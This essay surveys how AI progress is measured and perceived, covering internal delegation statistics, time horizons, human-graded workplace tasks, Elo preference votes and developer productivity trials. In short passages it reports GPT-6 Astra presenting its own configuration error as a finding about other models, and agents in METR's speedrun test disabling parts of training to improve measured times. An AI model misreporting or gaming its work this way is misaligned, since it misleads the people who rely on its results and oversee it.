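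Despite these failure rates, the median respondent in a survey of 101 research staff said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months, iXBT reports. The choice was hypothetical, so the figure is only a rough sign of how much they value the tools.

### When people change what they delegate

OpenAI warns that some of the rise from 23% to 46% may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. For example, if agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference tasks, the overall rate would be 52% when researchers delegated equal numbers of each. If researchers learned from experience to make four-fifths of their requests about monitoring, the overall rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

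The effect can also go the other way and make a better model look worse. Suppose a new model is ten points better at both kinds of task, with rates of 89% on monitoring and 35% on inference, and researchers respond by trusting it with more inference work. If monitoring drops from four-fifths of the tasks back to half, the overall rate falls from the old model's 68% to 62%.

Both kinds of change seem to have happened at OpenAI. Its September report shows especially large increases in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of task with the highest success rates in the table. That shift would raise the average success rate. But OpenAI also says researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would lower it. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of that downward effect, because a vague three-hour request can be much harder than a precise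 one.

OpenAI could remove much of the distortion by calculating what the October success rate would have been with March's mix of tasks. That would still miss changes within each category, such as researchers learning which inference jobs an agent can handle. Choosing better tasks makes the agents more useful to researchers, but it doesn't show whether the models have improved.

### Naam's thirtyfold gap

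*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses company data to argue that well-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He finds that the task lengths projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, or roughly nine hours and six hours.

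Those longer horizons are Naam's projections from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five index points. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Projections beyond that could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since this takes an error of only five index points.

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, which narrows the gap and so works against his own argument. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve where the log-odds of success fall by 0.5 with each doubling of task length, that higher requirement shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.6. Naam says the uncertainty in his adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions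 much, but a ratio at 80% success is much more sensitive to bad requests than a ratio at 50% would be.

Differences in whose time is measured may explain even more of the gap. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well can be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's 16 minutes refers to one of its own researchers, an outside contractor might need 160 minutes, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. Naam acknowledges this difference but replies, correctly, that his gaps are far more than tenfold. Still, the remaining threefold gap is smaller than the sixfold one METR found when maintainers judged the work instead of automated tests. Messier tasks and stricter users could easily account for it.

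But that is the most favourable case for the benchmarks. Tenfold is the top of the range, and OpenAI describes its task lengths only as the estimated time a human would take. If those estimates are already based on someone like METR's contractors, no correction is needed and the whole gap remains. On these data, the like-for-like gap could be anywhere between threefold and thirtyfold. Wherever it falls in that range, Naam is right that nobody should read a nine-hour benchmark horizon as nine hours of a company's own research work.

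Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which would matter more for forecasts. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, real work would trail the benchmarks by less than two years. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

A rough calculation shows that the success rates in OpenAI's November report can support either a fast or a slow trend. The calculation uses 2.8 hours as the typical length of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones, then draws the kind of curve METR uses through the two success rates for each month.

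| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's 131 days. The 80% horizon barely changes, because the October curve is flatter. The 80% figures are only a rough guide, since they extrapolate from tasks of over two hours to much shorter ones. But they suggest that agents got much better at half-day tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones, which could explain why Naam found slow growth in the same months that OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled.

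The 80% horizon could also stall while the models improved if researchers responded to better agents by sending them vaguer requests. Google published data for only one period, so the evidence for a widening gap comes only from OpenAI, which changed its method between its two reports. Naam's case is therefore much stronger on the current level than on the trend.

### Work that colleagues grade by hand

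Another approach is to give AI a fixed set of real tasks from one workplace and have people grade the results. Epoch AI proposed doing this regularly, starting with its researcher Anson Ho. In February 2026, he tried to hand his tasks to AI agents, which failed all of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October Epoch had a larger test with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

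In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders use a rubric of what they would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% means the task is ready to automate. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. If a person had submitted the work, every piece would have been sent back for revision or thrown out.

A score of 65% doesn't mean 65% of the work is done, because the models may have met the easier requirements. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who checked only whether the report had a clear finding would have given it credit.

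*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason to keep people as the graders.

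The best average rose from 65% to 82% between the two reports, though small changes to the tasks could account for part of the increase. Still, no task was ready to automate. The newer model may be much more useful for first drafts, but it is not yet any more useful to someone who wants to hand over a whole task without checking the work.

The zero also results partly from how Epoch runs the test. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers remove each task that models master, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. Readers need a count of the removed tasks as well as the scores on the rest to see how much of the job AI has taken over.

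The Remote Labor Index, which uses paid freelance projects, also relies on human graders, but it has recorded fast growth in the share of projects AI can automate. Graders compare each result with a professional's and count the project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good. The best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Those newer models also had a stronger harness, so not all of the gain came from the models themselves. Anthropic has since reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

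These results suggest that at least some benchmark progress carries over to real work. The best model still can't complete most of the projects, but the share it can complete has grown about sixteenfold. But the projects have a clear brief and a finished example to compare against, and work inside an organisation often has neither.

Benchmark gains seem to carry over least to work that requires judgement, as METR's November 2026 tasks also suggested. Epoch's graders found models better at well-defined work, such as coding, than at open-ended work, such as choosing what to investigate. One likely reason is that developers train models mostly on work that a program can check.

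However, part of the gap may come from the graders. Experts disagree about open-ended work, and the maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. Even a perfect model would lose marks under that standard. A human baseline is therefore essential, because a score of 60% from expert graders could be close to the best that anyone achieves.

### When an agent is worth its cost

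METR's expenditure horizon is the budget below which an agent is better value than a person. In the NanoGPT speedrun, it reached at most $3,300. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* puts the total human effort in the contest at about $250,000, so the best agent's horizon was just over 1% of that.

Someone with $2,000 to spend on a small speed-up might rightly choose the best agent, but with $50,000 they would do better to hire people, because the agents ran out of useful ideas long before the money ran out. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle but considered most of them minor changes to settings, though he singled out one optimisation by GPT-5.5 as clever.

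The test also showed how much careful checking can change a result. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed at first to have sped up the training, but METR found that their gains were noise. Some agents cheated by turning off parts of the training just before it finished, which improved the measured time but would be useless in practice.

METR tested no model newer than Claude Opus 4.8, so these amounts are probably too low for the best agents of late 2026. The amounts also describe agents working alone, while most researchers use them as assistants. A person who knows when to use an agent should in theory get more for the same money than either could alone. To measure that benefit, METR would need to compare the same researchers with and without AI, an experiment it considers informative but hard to organise. The benefit isn't guaranteed, since METR found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed a group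 of open-source developers, at a time when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves.

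## Why the same gain looks large to some people and small to others

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, and many reviewers were disappointed. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* quotes him with approval. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects headlines from the same weeks, in which New Scientist reported "modest gains" and a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Yet Epoch AI found large benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and on its capability scale that step was possibly twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

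Newport had a technical argument for his disappointment. GPT-3 and GPT-4, he argued, improved mainly because OpenAI trained larger models on more text, which made them better at nearly everything. When the returns from this began to shrink, companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. He thought this raised scores on specific benchmarks without the broad leaps of earlier years. He may be right that the gains became narrower. But he also asked whether AI was about as good as it would get for a while, and models have kept improving since. By June 2026, the top model on Epoch's public index scored 12.5 points above GPT-5, about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

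### Three generations on four measures

A single benchmark rarely spans three generations of models, so Epoch AI used different tests for each step from one generation to the next. It chose tests that were widely cited at the time and that the older model struggled with. Those tests left room for a large gain at each step, so the comparison can show that both gains were large but not which was larger. Epoch describes the comparison as difficult and subjective.

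The New Scientist writer told Obsolete that he had two older tests in mind, MMLU and the coding test HumanEval. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 42 points higher than GPT-3, and GPT-5 added only a few more, but by then the test was close to saturation. HumanEval appears below with three measures that are further from saturation.

| Measure | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
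| HumanEval score | 67 points | 26 points | 0.4 |
| METR's 50% time horizon, in doublings | 5.2 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Epoch's capability scale | 0.61 units | 0.99 units | 1.6 |
| METR's 50% time horizon, in minutes | 5 | 132 | 27 |

The two time-horizon rows use the same data. METR's estimates at the time were about nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Epoch calculates that the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which Obsolete interprets as a relative slowdown. But the first interval lasted 34 months and the second only 29, so the horizon doubled roughly every six and a half months in the first and slightly faster in the second.

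"Possibly twice" comes from the figure of 1.6. Ho and colleagues, who built the scale, noticed that this figure clashed with how people felt and suggested two explanations. The first is that OpenAI released many more notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so people had already seen much of the improvement by the time GPT-5 came out. The second is that the values for early models are unreliable because they are based on few scores. Epoch AI still urges caution with index estimates from before 2023.

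Another reason to doubt the 1.6 is that the "GPT-3" in this comparison is text-davinci-001, a 2021 version that could already follow instructions. Obsolete points out that the original 2020 model barely could. Starting from the improved version makes the first step look smaller. If the original belonged 0.38 units lower on the scale, the two steps would be equal.

Even with perfect data, the ratio would depend on the assumed curve behind the scale, as Lewis objects in *General capability*. Epoch AI claims that equal steps on its index are equally "impressive", but no one has tested this against what impresses people. GPT-5 was clearly far better than GPT-4, but it is not established that its step was twice as large, so we can't say the reviewers got that wrong.

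### How votes become ratings, and why small steps are hard to see

One way to measure what people notice is to show them answers from two unnamed models and ask which is better. The website LMArena does this on a large scale and turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In the Elo system, the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

where A and B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50%. Since only the difference counts, someone who knows the share of votes can also work backwards to the ratings. If A wins 76% of its comparisons with B, it must be about 200 points ahead.

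Now suppose a company's best model improves by 200 points in a year. If the company releases it all at once, users prefer the new model to the old one in 76% of comparisons. If it releases four models, each 50 points better than the last, each one wins only 57% against its predecessor. The customers end the year with the same model in both cases. (The odds of winning multiply. A 50-point lead means odds of 1.33 to 1, and 1.33 multiplied by itself four times is about 3.2, the odds for 200 points.)

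A 57% preference is very hard for one person to detect, because hardly anyone makes enough careful comparisons before forming an opinion of a new model. It takes about 200 comparisons for a 57% share to be two standard errors from an even split, but only about 15 for a 76% share.

Releases have become more frequent. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median leader has lasted about seven weeks. Epoch estimates that the frontier has recently risen about 15 points a year, or about 2 points in seven weeks. On the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, 2 points would raise a score of 50% to about 54%. By the figures above, GPT-4 was about 15 points ahead of GPT-3, and people who had tried no models in between saw that whole gain in one day. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the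 arc of progress* similarly argues that progress felt slower in the summer of 2025 because each release was a smaller step.

### The model a person remembers

The size of GPT-5's lead depends greatly on which earlier model someone had been using. The table gives the values from Ho and colleagues' three-generation comparison, with the lead converted to points on Epoch's public index.

| Earlier OpenAI model | Capability | GPT-5's lead | Lead in index points |
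|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.62 | 0.99 | 24 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 1.76 | 0.85 | 20 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 2.26 | 0.35 | 8 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 2.08 | 0.53 | 13 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2.48 | 0.13 | 3 |

A person who had used o3 every day saw a gain of 3 points when they switched to GPT-5, about an eighth of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If they expected GPT-5 to beat o3 by as much as GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3, they expected a gain of 15 points.

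Obsolete attributes most of GPT-5's bad reviews to a mismatch in what critics compared each model with. They compared GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, but remembered GPT-4 as an advance on much older technology. However, many ChatGPT users had come to GPT-4 from GPT-3.5, whose time horizon METR estimated at 36 seconds. By that measure, the upgrade that astonished them in 2023 was about an eightfold gain, much smaller than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

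People may also remember GPT-4 as better than it was. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5* recounts how a tester tried to compare new models with a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The tester struggled to find any interesting task the old model could do, and none of its code worked.

Comparing GPT-5 with o3 made sense for a customer who already had o3, but the two models were released only four months apart, and anyone judging whether progress has stalled has to allow for that. A gain of 0.13 units in four months is about 0.4 units a year, which matches the long-run trend in the same data, although a gain this small is too uncertain to be strong evidence. Wildeford reached a similar verdict at launch in *GPT-5*, describing the model as an incremental step that was very much on trend.

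The same kind of comparison had made GPT-4.5 look worse six months earlier. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports a score of 36.7% on a set of competition maths problems, up from 9.3% for GPT-4o. That is a big gain for a model that answers without reasoning first. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had already released, scored 87.3%, so people who used o3-mini for maths would have seen GPT-4.5 as a step backwards.

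### Easy tasks and unfamiliar fields

A better model can't improve much on an answer that was already good. Suppose 80% of a person's requests are so easy that the old and new models do equally well, and the person picks between them at random. On the other 20%, the new model wins nine times out of ten. Overall, it wins 58% of the comparisons, a lead of about 56 Elo points. Someone who sent only the hard requests to the same two models would see the new one win 90% of the time, a lead of about 380 points.

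Early generations of models had more to fix in ordinary use. When chatbots learned to follow instructions, they went from useless for most people to useful for hundreds of things, so the gain felt revolutionary. Obsolete suggests that gains which open up so many new uses become rarer as models improve. That seems plausible for everyday conversation, though a model that can finish a week's work unaided would open up new uses too.

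Much of the later progress was in fields most users can't assess. Lovely (2025), in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, gives the example of a set of very hard science questions. The best model barely beat random guessing in June 2023, and by September 2024 OpenAI's o1 had passed human experts. Few people ask graduate-level science questions, so few would have noticed. They did notice when chatbots miscounted the letters in "strawberry", and Lovely argues that such mistakes make it easy to dismiss progress elsewhere. (He also writes Obsolete, so the two articles aren't independent.)

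Programmers were in a much better position to notice the progress. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, went from 4.4% to about 72% in the year before Lovely wrote. But programmers see an unrepresentative part of the progress, because AI developers have worked especially hard on code. Programmers who assume that models have improved as much at everything else, and occasional users who assume they haven't improved at all, both mistakenly generalize from their own use.

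### Default models and the launch itself

ChatGPT used a router to send simple requests to a fast version of GPT-5 and harder ones to a version that reasoned first. The capability value of 2.61 is for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, so users whose questions went to the fast version were judging a weaker model than the one in Epoch's comparison. Obsolete reports that bugs marred the launch and that users couldn't easily tell which version had answered them.

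By contrast, many casual users had stayed with GPT-4o, the old default, and saw several steps of progress at once if the router gave them a reasoning model. This may be why Wildeford called GPT-5 a big win in usability for ordinary people but found that experts, who had switched to o3 months before, were unimpressed.

Some of the complaints were about GPT-5's tone rather than its ability. More than 4,000 people signed a petition for the return of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had withdrawn without warning. Futurism reports that users found the new model "cold", and that OpenAI brought back older models for paying customers and promised to make GPT-5 warmer. Such a petition is good evidence of which model people liked but poor evidence of which could solve harder problems, and preference votes have the same weakness.

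OpenAI also raised expectations that GPT-5 couldn't meet. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had compared the model to having an adviser with a PhD in any subject and said that it scared him. The name raised expectations further. Understanding AI argues that people had expected GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5, and that OpenAI gave it a lesser name because it disappointed. The same article suggests that o1 should have been called GPT-5. On the values above, GPT-4's successor would then have been 0.64 units better, about the same as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the model released in August 2025 would have been a further 0.35 units better. With those names, the same models would have looked like a good generation and a modest follow-up instead of one disappointing generation.

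These impressions affected opinion in Washington. Two days after GPT-5's launch, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, was struck by how widely people in the capital believed GPT-5 was a failure, though he thought it wasn't.

### Blind votes on GPT-4.5

Most of these explanations are hard to test with launch reviews because the reviewers knew which model they were using. A blind comparison hides the model's name, price and marketing.

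GPT-4.5 is an informal example. It took about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, tried it for a few days before its release in February 2025. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) quotes his notes, in which he described everything as "a little bit better" in ways that were hard to point to. He remembered having the same trouble two years earlier, at an event where people looked for prompts that clearly showed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5.

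He then polled his followers on X. Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price* reproduces his description of the poll. He picked five amusing prompts meant to test things like creativity and humour, posted an answer from each model side by side, and asked people to vote for the better one. He kept the models' identities hidden for eight hours.

GPT-4.5 lost four of the five votes. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* gives GPT-4.5's vote share on the first three questions as 56%, 43% and 35%. Willison says the older model was GPT-4o, while others say it was GPT-4. Mowshowitz, in *On GPT-4.5*, also preferred the older model's answer on three of the five questions, though he thought both answers to those three were bad.

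The poll is weak evidence that GPT-4.5 was worse. However many people voted, they all judged the same five pairs of answers. If GPT-4.5 gave the better answer to 57% of such prompts, it would still lose at least four out of five about one time in nine. Karpathy also chose the prompts himself, and the voters were his followers. But the result does count against the idea that GPT-4.5 was obviously better at writing. Some of GPT-4.5's admirers replied that the voters lacked taste, which may be true but is hard to check.

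OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three categories. Those rates correspond to Elo leads of about 48, 94 and 49 points, so two of the three are close to the 50-point step in the example above. OpenAI didn't state whether its testers knew which model was which. If the testers knew, the true preference could have been smaller.

Interconnects reports that when GPT-5 launched, it led LMArena's ratings, which are based on votes of this kind, while commentators were calling it a disappointment. Its first place doesn't contradict the people who found the improvement small, because it shows only that voters preferred GPT-5 to other current models, not by how much.

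None of these comparisons shows whether people notice an upgrade in normal use. To find out, a company would have to give some customers a new model without telling them, leave the others on the old one, and later ask both groups whether anything had changed. Votes on pairs of answers probably overstate what people notice, because voters see the two answers side by side, while a customer has to compare today's answer with a memory of last month's.

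### Weber, Fechner and exponential growth

People sometimes explain muted reactions to AI progress with a law about the senses. In the 1830s, the German physiologist Ernst Weber had people lift pairs of weights and judge which was heavier. The smallest difference they could reliably detect was a roughly constant fraction of the weight, about one part in 40, so they could notice 25 grams added to one kilogram but needed 50 grams added to two.

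Gustav Fechner built on this in 1860. He assumed that every just noticeable difference adds the same amount of sensation. If each of those steps multiplies the stimulus by the same factor, then

sensation = k × log(stimulus / threshold),

where the threshold is the weakest stimulus a person can detect and k is a constant for the sense in question. On this formula, known as the Weber-Fechner law, each doubling of a stimulus feels like an equal step. It's only an approximation. In the 1950s the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to rate sensations with numbers and got results that fitted a different curve, on which the sensation of an electric shock grows faster than the current.

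Applying the law to AI is only an analogy. A weight has a mass in grams, but there is no agreed quantity of "model quality" for people to sense, and nobody has measured the smallest difference in it that they can detect. The analogy also fails to explain the case it seems to fit, which is that GPT-5 felt like a smaller advance than GPT-4. If people responded to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, GPT-5's gain of 4.6 doublings should have felt nearly as big as GPT-4's gain of 5.2.

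Weber's idea of a threshold is more helpful than Fechner's formula. In experiments where people compare pairs, psychologists often define a just noticeable difference as one that people judge correctly 75% of the time. A 200-point Elo gap is close to that threshold, because the higher-rated model has an expected win rate of 76%, and a 50-point gap is well below it. Several gains that are each too small to notice can therefore add up to a noticeable one. The comparison is loose, because there is a correct answer about which of two weights is heavier, while two people can prefer different responses without either being wrong.

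Exponential-growth bias, a separate idea, is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth when making forecasts. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an invented pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to estimate the value five years later. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000. In experiments like this one, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

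Someone with this bias who saw time horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours might expect 6 or 7 next instead of 8, and their forecasts would fall further short with every doubling. But the series in the experiment was artificial and simple, so it had a right answer. An AI forecaster also has to decide which measure to extrapolate and whether its growth will continue, so a low forecast isn't necessarily a biased one. The bias also can't explain the disappointment with GPT-5, because those critics had expected too much.

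Survey results in METR (2026) resemble the bias. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. These estimates imply that the multiple grew by 54% in the first year, but respondents expected it to grow by only 25% in the next. They could be right that growth will slow. The 2025 figure is also a recollection, and METR suspects that the estimates are too high in general.

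### What surveys of the public measure

Anthropic polled its own staff and US adults in August 2026 and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, which suggests that people outside the industry aren't simply failing to see what models can do. They disagreed about the future. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

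This is some evidence against the idea that the public just hasn't noticed the progress. Two people can agree about today's models and still disagree about how quickly they improved or what will come next. Anthropic's staff can see unreleased models and internal trends, which may make their forecasts better informed. But they chose to work at an AI company, and they own part of it or work among people who do, so they aren't a neutral group of experts.

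Stanford HAI (2026) reports a similar gap in a comparison not limited to one company. Experts expected generative AI to assist with 80% of US work hours by 2030, and the public expected 10%. But the question is about adoption, so a person could think the models are excellent and still give a low number because they expect offices to change slowly.

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view, while 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% said AI was advancing too fast, and in a later YouGov poll, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed.

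Those answers don't measure how big people think the gains are. Someone might say AI is moving too fast because they fear for their job or doubt that the government can keep up, even if they noticed nothing new in the latest chatbot. A better question is whether AI has developed faster than people expected. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports that 51% say it has, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a slight majority. Even this depends on what people expected, which neither figure shows. A person who expected nothing from AI and one who expected a great deal could give the same answer after seeing very different amounts of progress.

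## What personal reports of progress are worth as evidence

People who use AI models for their work can describe a new model much more specifically than people who answer opinion polls. In *On Recent AI Model Progress*, Dean Valentine (2025) described nine months of trying new models at ZeroPath, a company he had started with three friends to find security flaws in software. He was unimpressed. The essay went viral when he reposted it on the forum LessWrong as *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*.

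### A security company's disappointing run of models

ZeroPath's software reads a customer's code, identifies what the program should protect, and looks for ways to break in. In mid-2024 the company replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in parts of its product, and scores on its own tests soon neared the maximum. The new model also made fewer basic mistakes and described flaws better. Valentine then tried nearly every major release. He saw a minor improvement from the next version of Sonnet, which users call 3.6, and an even smaller one from 3.7. No other model, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference, although benchmark scores kept rising. Founders of AI start-ups in unrelated industries told him similar stories.

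He considered several explanations. Companies might be training their models on the test answers. Benchmarks might be too much like exams, with short, self-contained problems, while searching a large codebase requires a model to recall things it read much earlier. Or the models might be capable enough but too inclined to give answers that sound clever. ZeroPath's customers wanted reports only of flaws an attacker could exploit in a running service, but the models kept flagging harmless code, even after detailed instructions.

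Valentine concluded that the gains companies were reporting were "not reflective of economic usefulness or generality". That is a much broader claim than saying that new models hadn't helped ZeroPath, and several of the best replies asked him to narrow it. One commenter suggested he meant that reasoning models hadn't improved his application. Valentine edited the post because he thought the wording had exaggerated his difficulties. He explained that Claude 3.7 was better than 3.6 and handled most of ZeroPath's work, but was underwhelming. He also hadn't tried GPT-4.5, which was too expensive for his product. An OpenAI employee working on evaluations thought "narrow" was a better word than "bullshit", since the gains in mathematics and tightly defined coding were overwhelming, while the evidence on vaguer tasks was weaker.

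Another commenter who worked on the same security problem had seen much the same pattern. But his team suspected that OpenAI's reasoning models needed different prompts, which the team hadn't yet worked on. Part of the apparent lack of progress may therefore have come from software tuned for older models. ZeroPath may also have missed progress if it kept using the tests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly saturated, since those tests had little room to show later gains. However, Valentine also judged models by whether his developers found more bugs.

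A commenter named Byrnes cited a test by the search company Kagi, which keeps its questions private, as evidence against cheating. GPT-4.5 scored 69% and GPT-4o 48%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%. Byrnes worked out from the scores that the test had at least 62 questions. If it had only about that many, the gap between the two GPT models is probably real, but the gap between the two Claude models could easily be due to chance.

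Valentine also said that he would judge future progress mainly by tests like Claude's attempts to play a Pokémon game, which require a model to remember what happened earlier. A commenter posted a chart showing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had got much further in the game than its predecessors.

Security work changed greatly over the following year. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days*, pointed to rapid gains at finding flaws that a program's makers don't know about. On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, a speaker said that models could already find bugs if people tried hard, but that now "you don't really have to try very hard". When a reader asked Valentine in March 2026 whether he still saw similar results, someone replied in the thread that things were completely different. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*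 introduced a product meant to address the excess of trivial warnings Valentine had described, though this is a seller's account of its own product.

Valentine's report was probably accurate about his own product from August 2024 to March 2025, but it was a poor guide to the next year. METR's 50% time horizon for o1 was about 40 minutes in December 2024, and a thorough security review can take an expert days, so models could improve several times over and still be unable to do a whole review.

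### What a relative impression leaves out

People who call a new model "a huge leap" often don't say what they are comparing it with. Three people might say this about the same release for different reasons. Ana's success rate with AI on her usual tasks has risen from 30% to 70%. Ben's has risen from 78% to 82%, but he only delegates work that a model gets right at least 80% of the time, so he can now hand over a job he used to do himself. Carla last tried AI a year ago and credits this release with improvements that came from earlier ones. Only Ana's experience is good evidence that this release is much better than the one before it.

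Ben would have called Ana's gain useless, because 70% is still below his threshold. Two people can therefore describe the same model in opposite ways without contradicting each other, even if they started from the same older model. (Which older model someone remembers also matters, as the reactions to GPT-5 showed.)

In one reply to Valentine, a consultant wrote that in about six months, AI at his firm had gone from a tool worth an hour's training to one that could automate about half of the firm's work for $50 per person a month. Valentine had seen almost no improvement over much the same period. But the consultant used models to gather public information and check ideas, while Valentine needed them to find exploitable flaws in large programs. The consultant's estimate of half also needed explaining, because when asked what "automate" meant, he said it was partly replacing people's work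 but more often speeding it up.

People in the same job can also use words differently. The security specialist who agreed with Valentine called Claude 3.7 Sonnet a big release, while Valentine called its effect an even smaller bump than the one before. Without a count of flaws found and false alarms, we can't tell whether they got different results or just described similar results differently.

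Style can affect impressions too. *A Bear Case* argues that a more appealing personality can make a model feel smarter, and suggests that this explains much of the affection for one version of Claude Sonnet. Its author was at first impressed by summaries from OpenAI's Deep Research tool, which seemed dense and intelligent, but later decided that most were poor in substance.

### Developers who felt faster and worked slower

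A randomized trial can show how far such feelings are from the truth. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude models.

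Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI. At those rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, and the developers would believe it had taken 80.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers' misperception is more certain, because even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they perceived. The trial doesn't show why they misjudged it, but work may feel quicker when it takes less effort. It also doesn't show that AI slows down developers in general. These developers knew their code extremely well, so they had less to gain than a newcomer from a tool that could read it for them.

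The result also went out of date quickly. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he could believe AI had been slowing him down a few months earlier, but found this much harder to believe of newer models. He thought people would be wrong to still cite the finding three months later. He had also kept some important or daunting tasks out of the trial because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. If other participants did the same, the trial may have missed some of the tasks on which AI helped most.

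### A follow-up that developers didn't want to join

That problem became much worse when METR repeated the experiment in August 2025. METR (2026) had data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the raw results are weak evidence of a speed-up.

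Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains that people were sharing METR's figure of 18% less time per task as proof of an 18% productivity boost. METR had said the data were too unreliable for that. The arithmetic is also wrong, because someone who needs 18% less time per task can do 22% more tasks.

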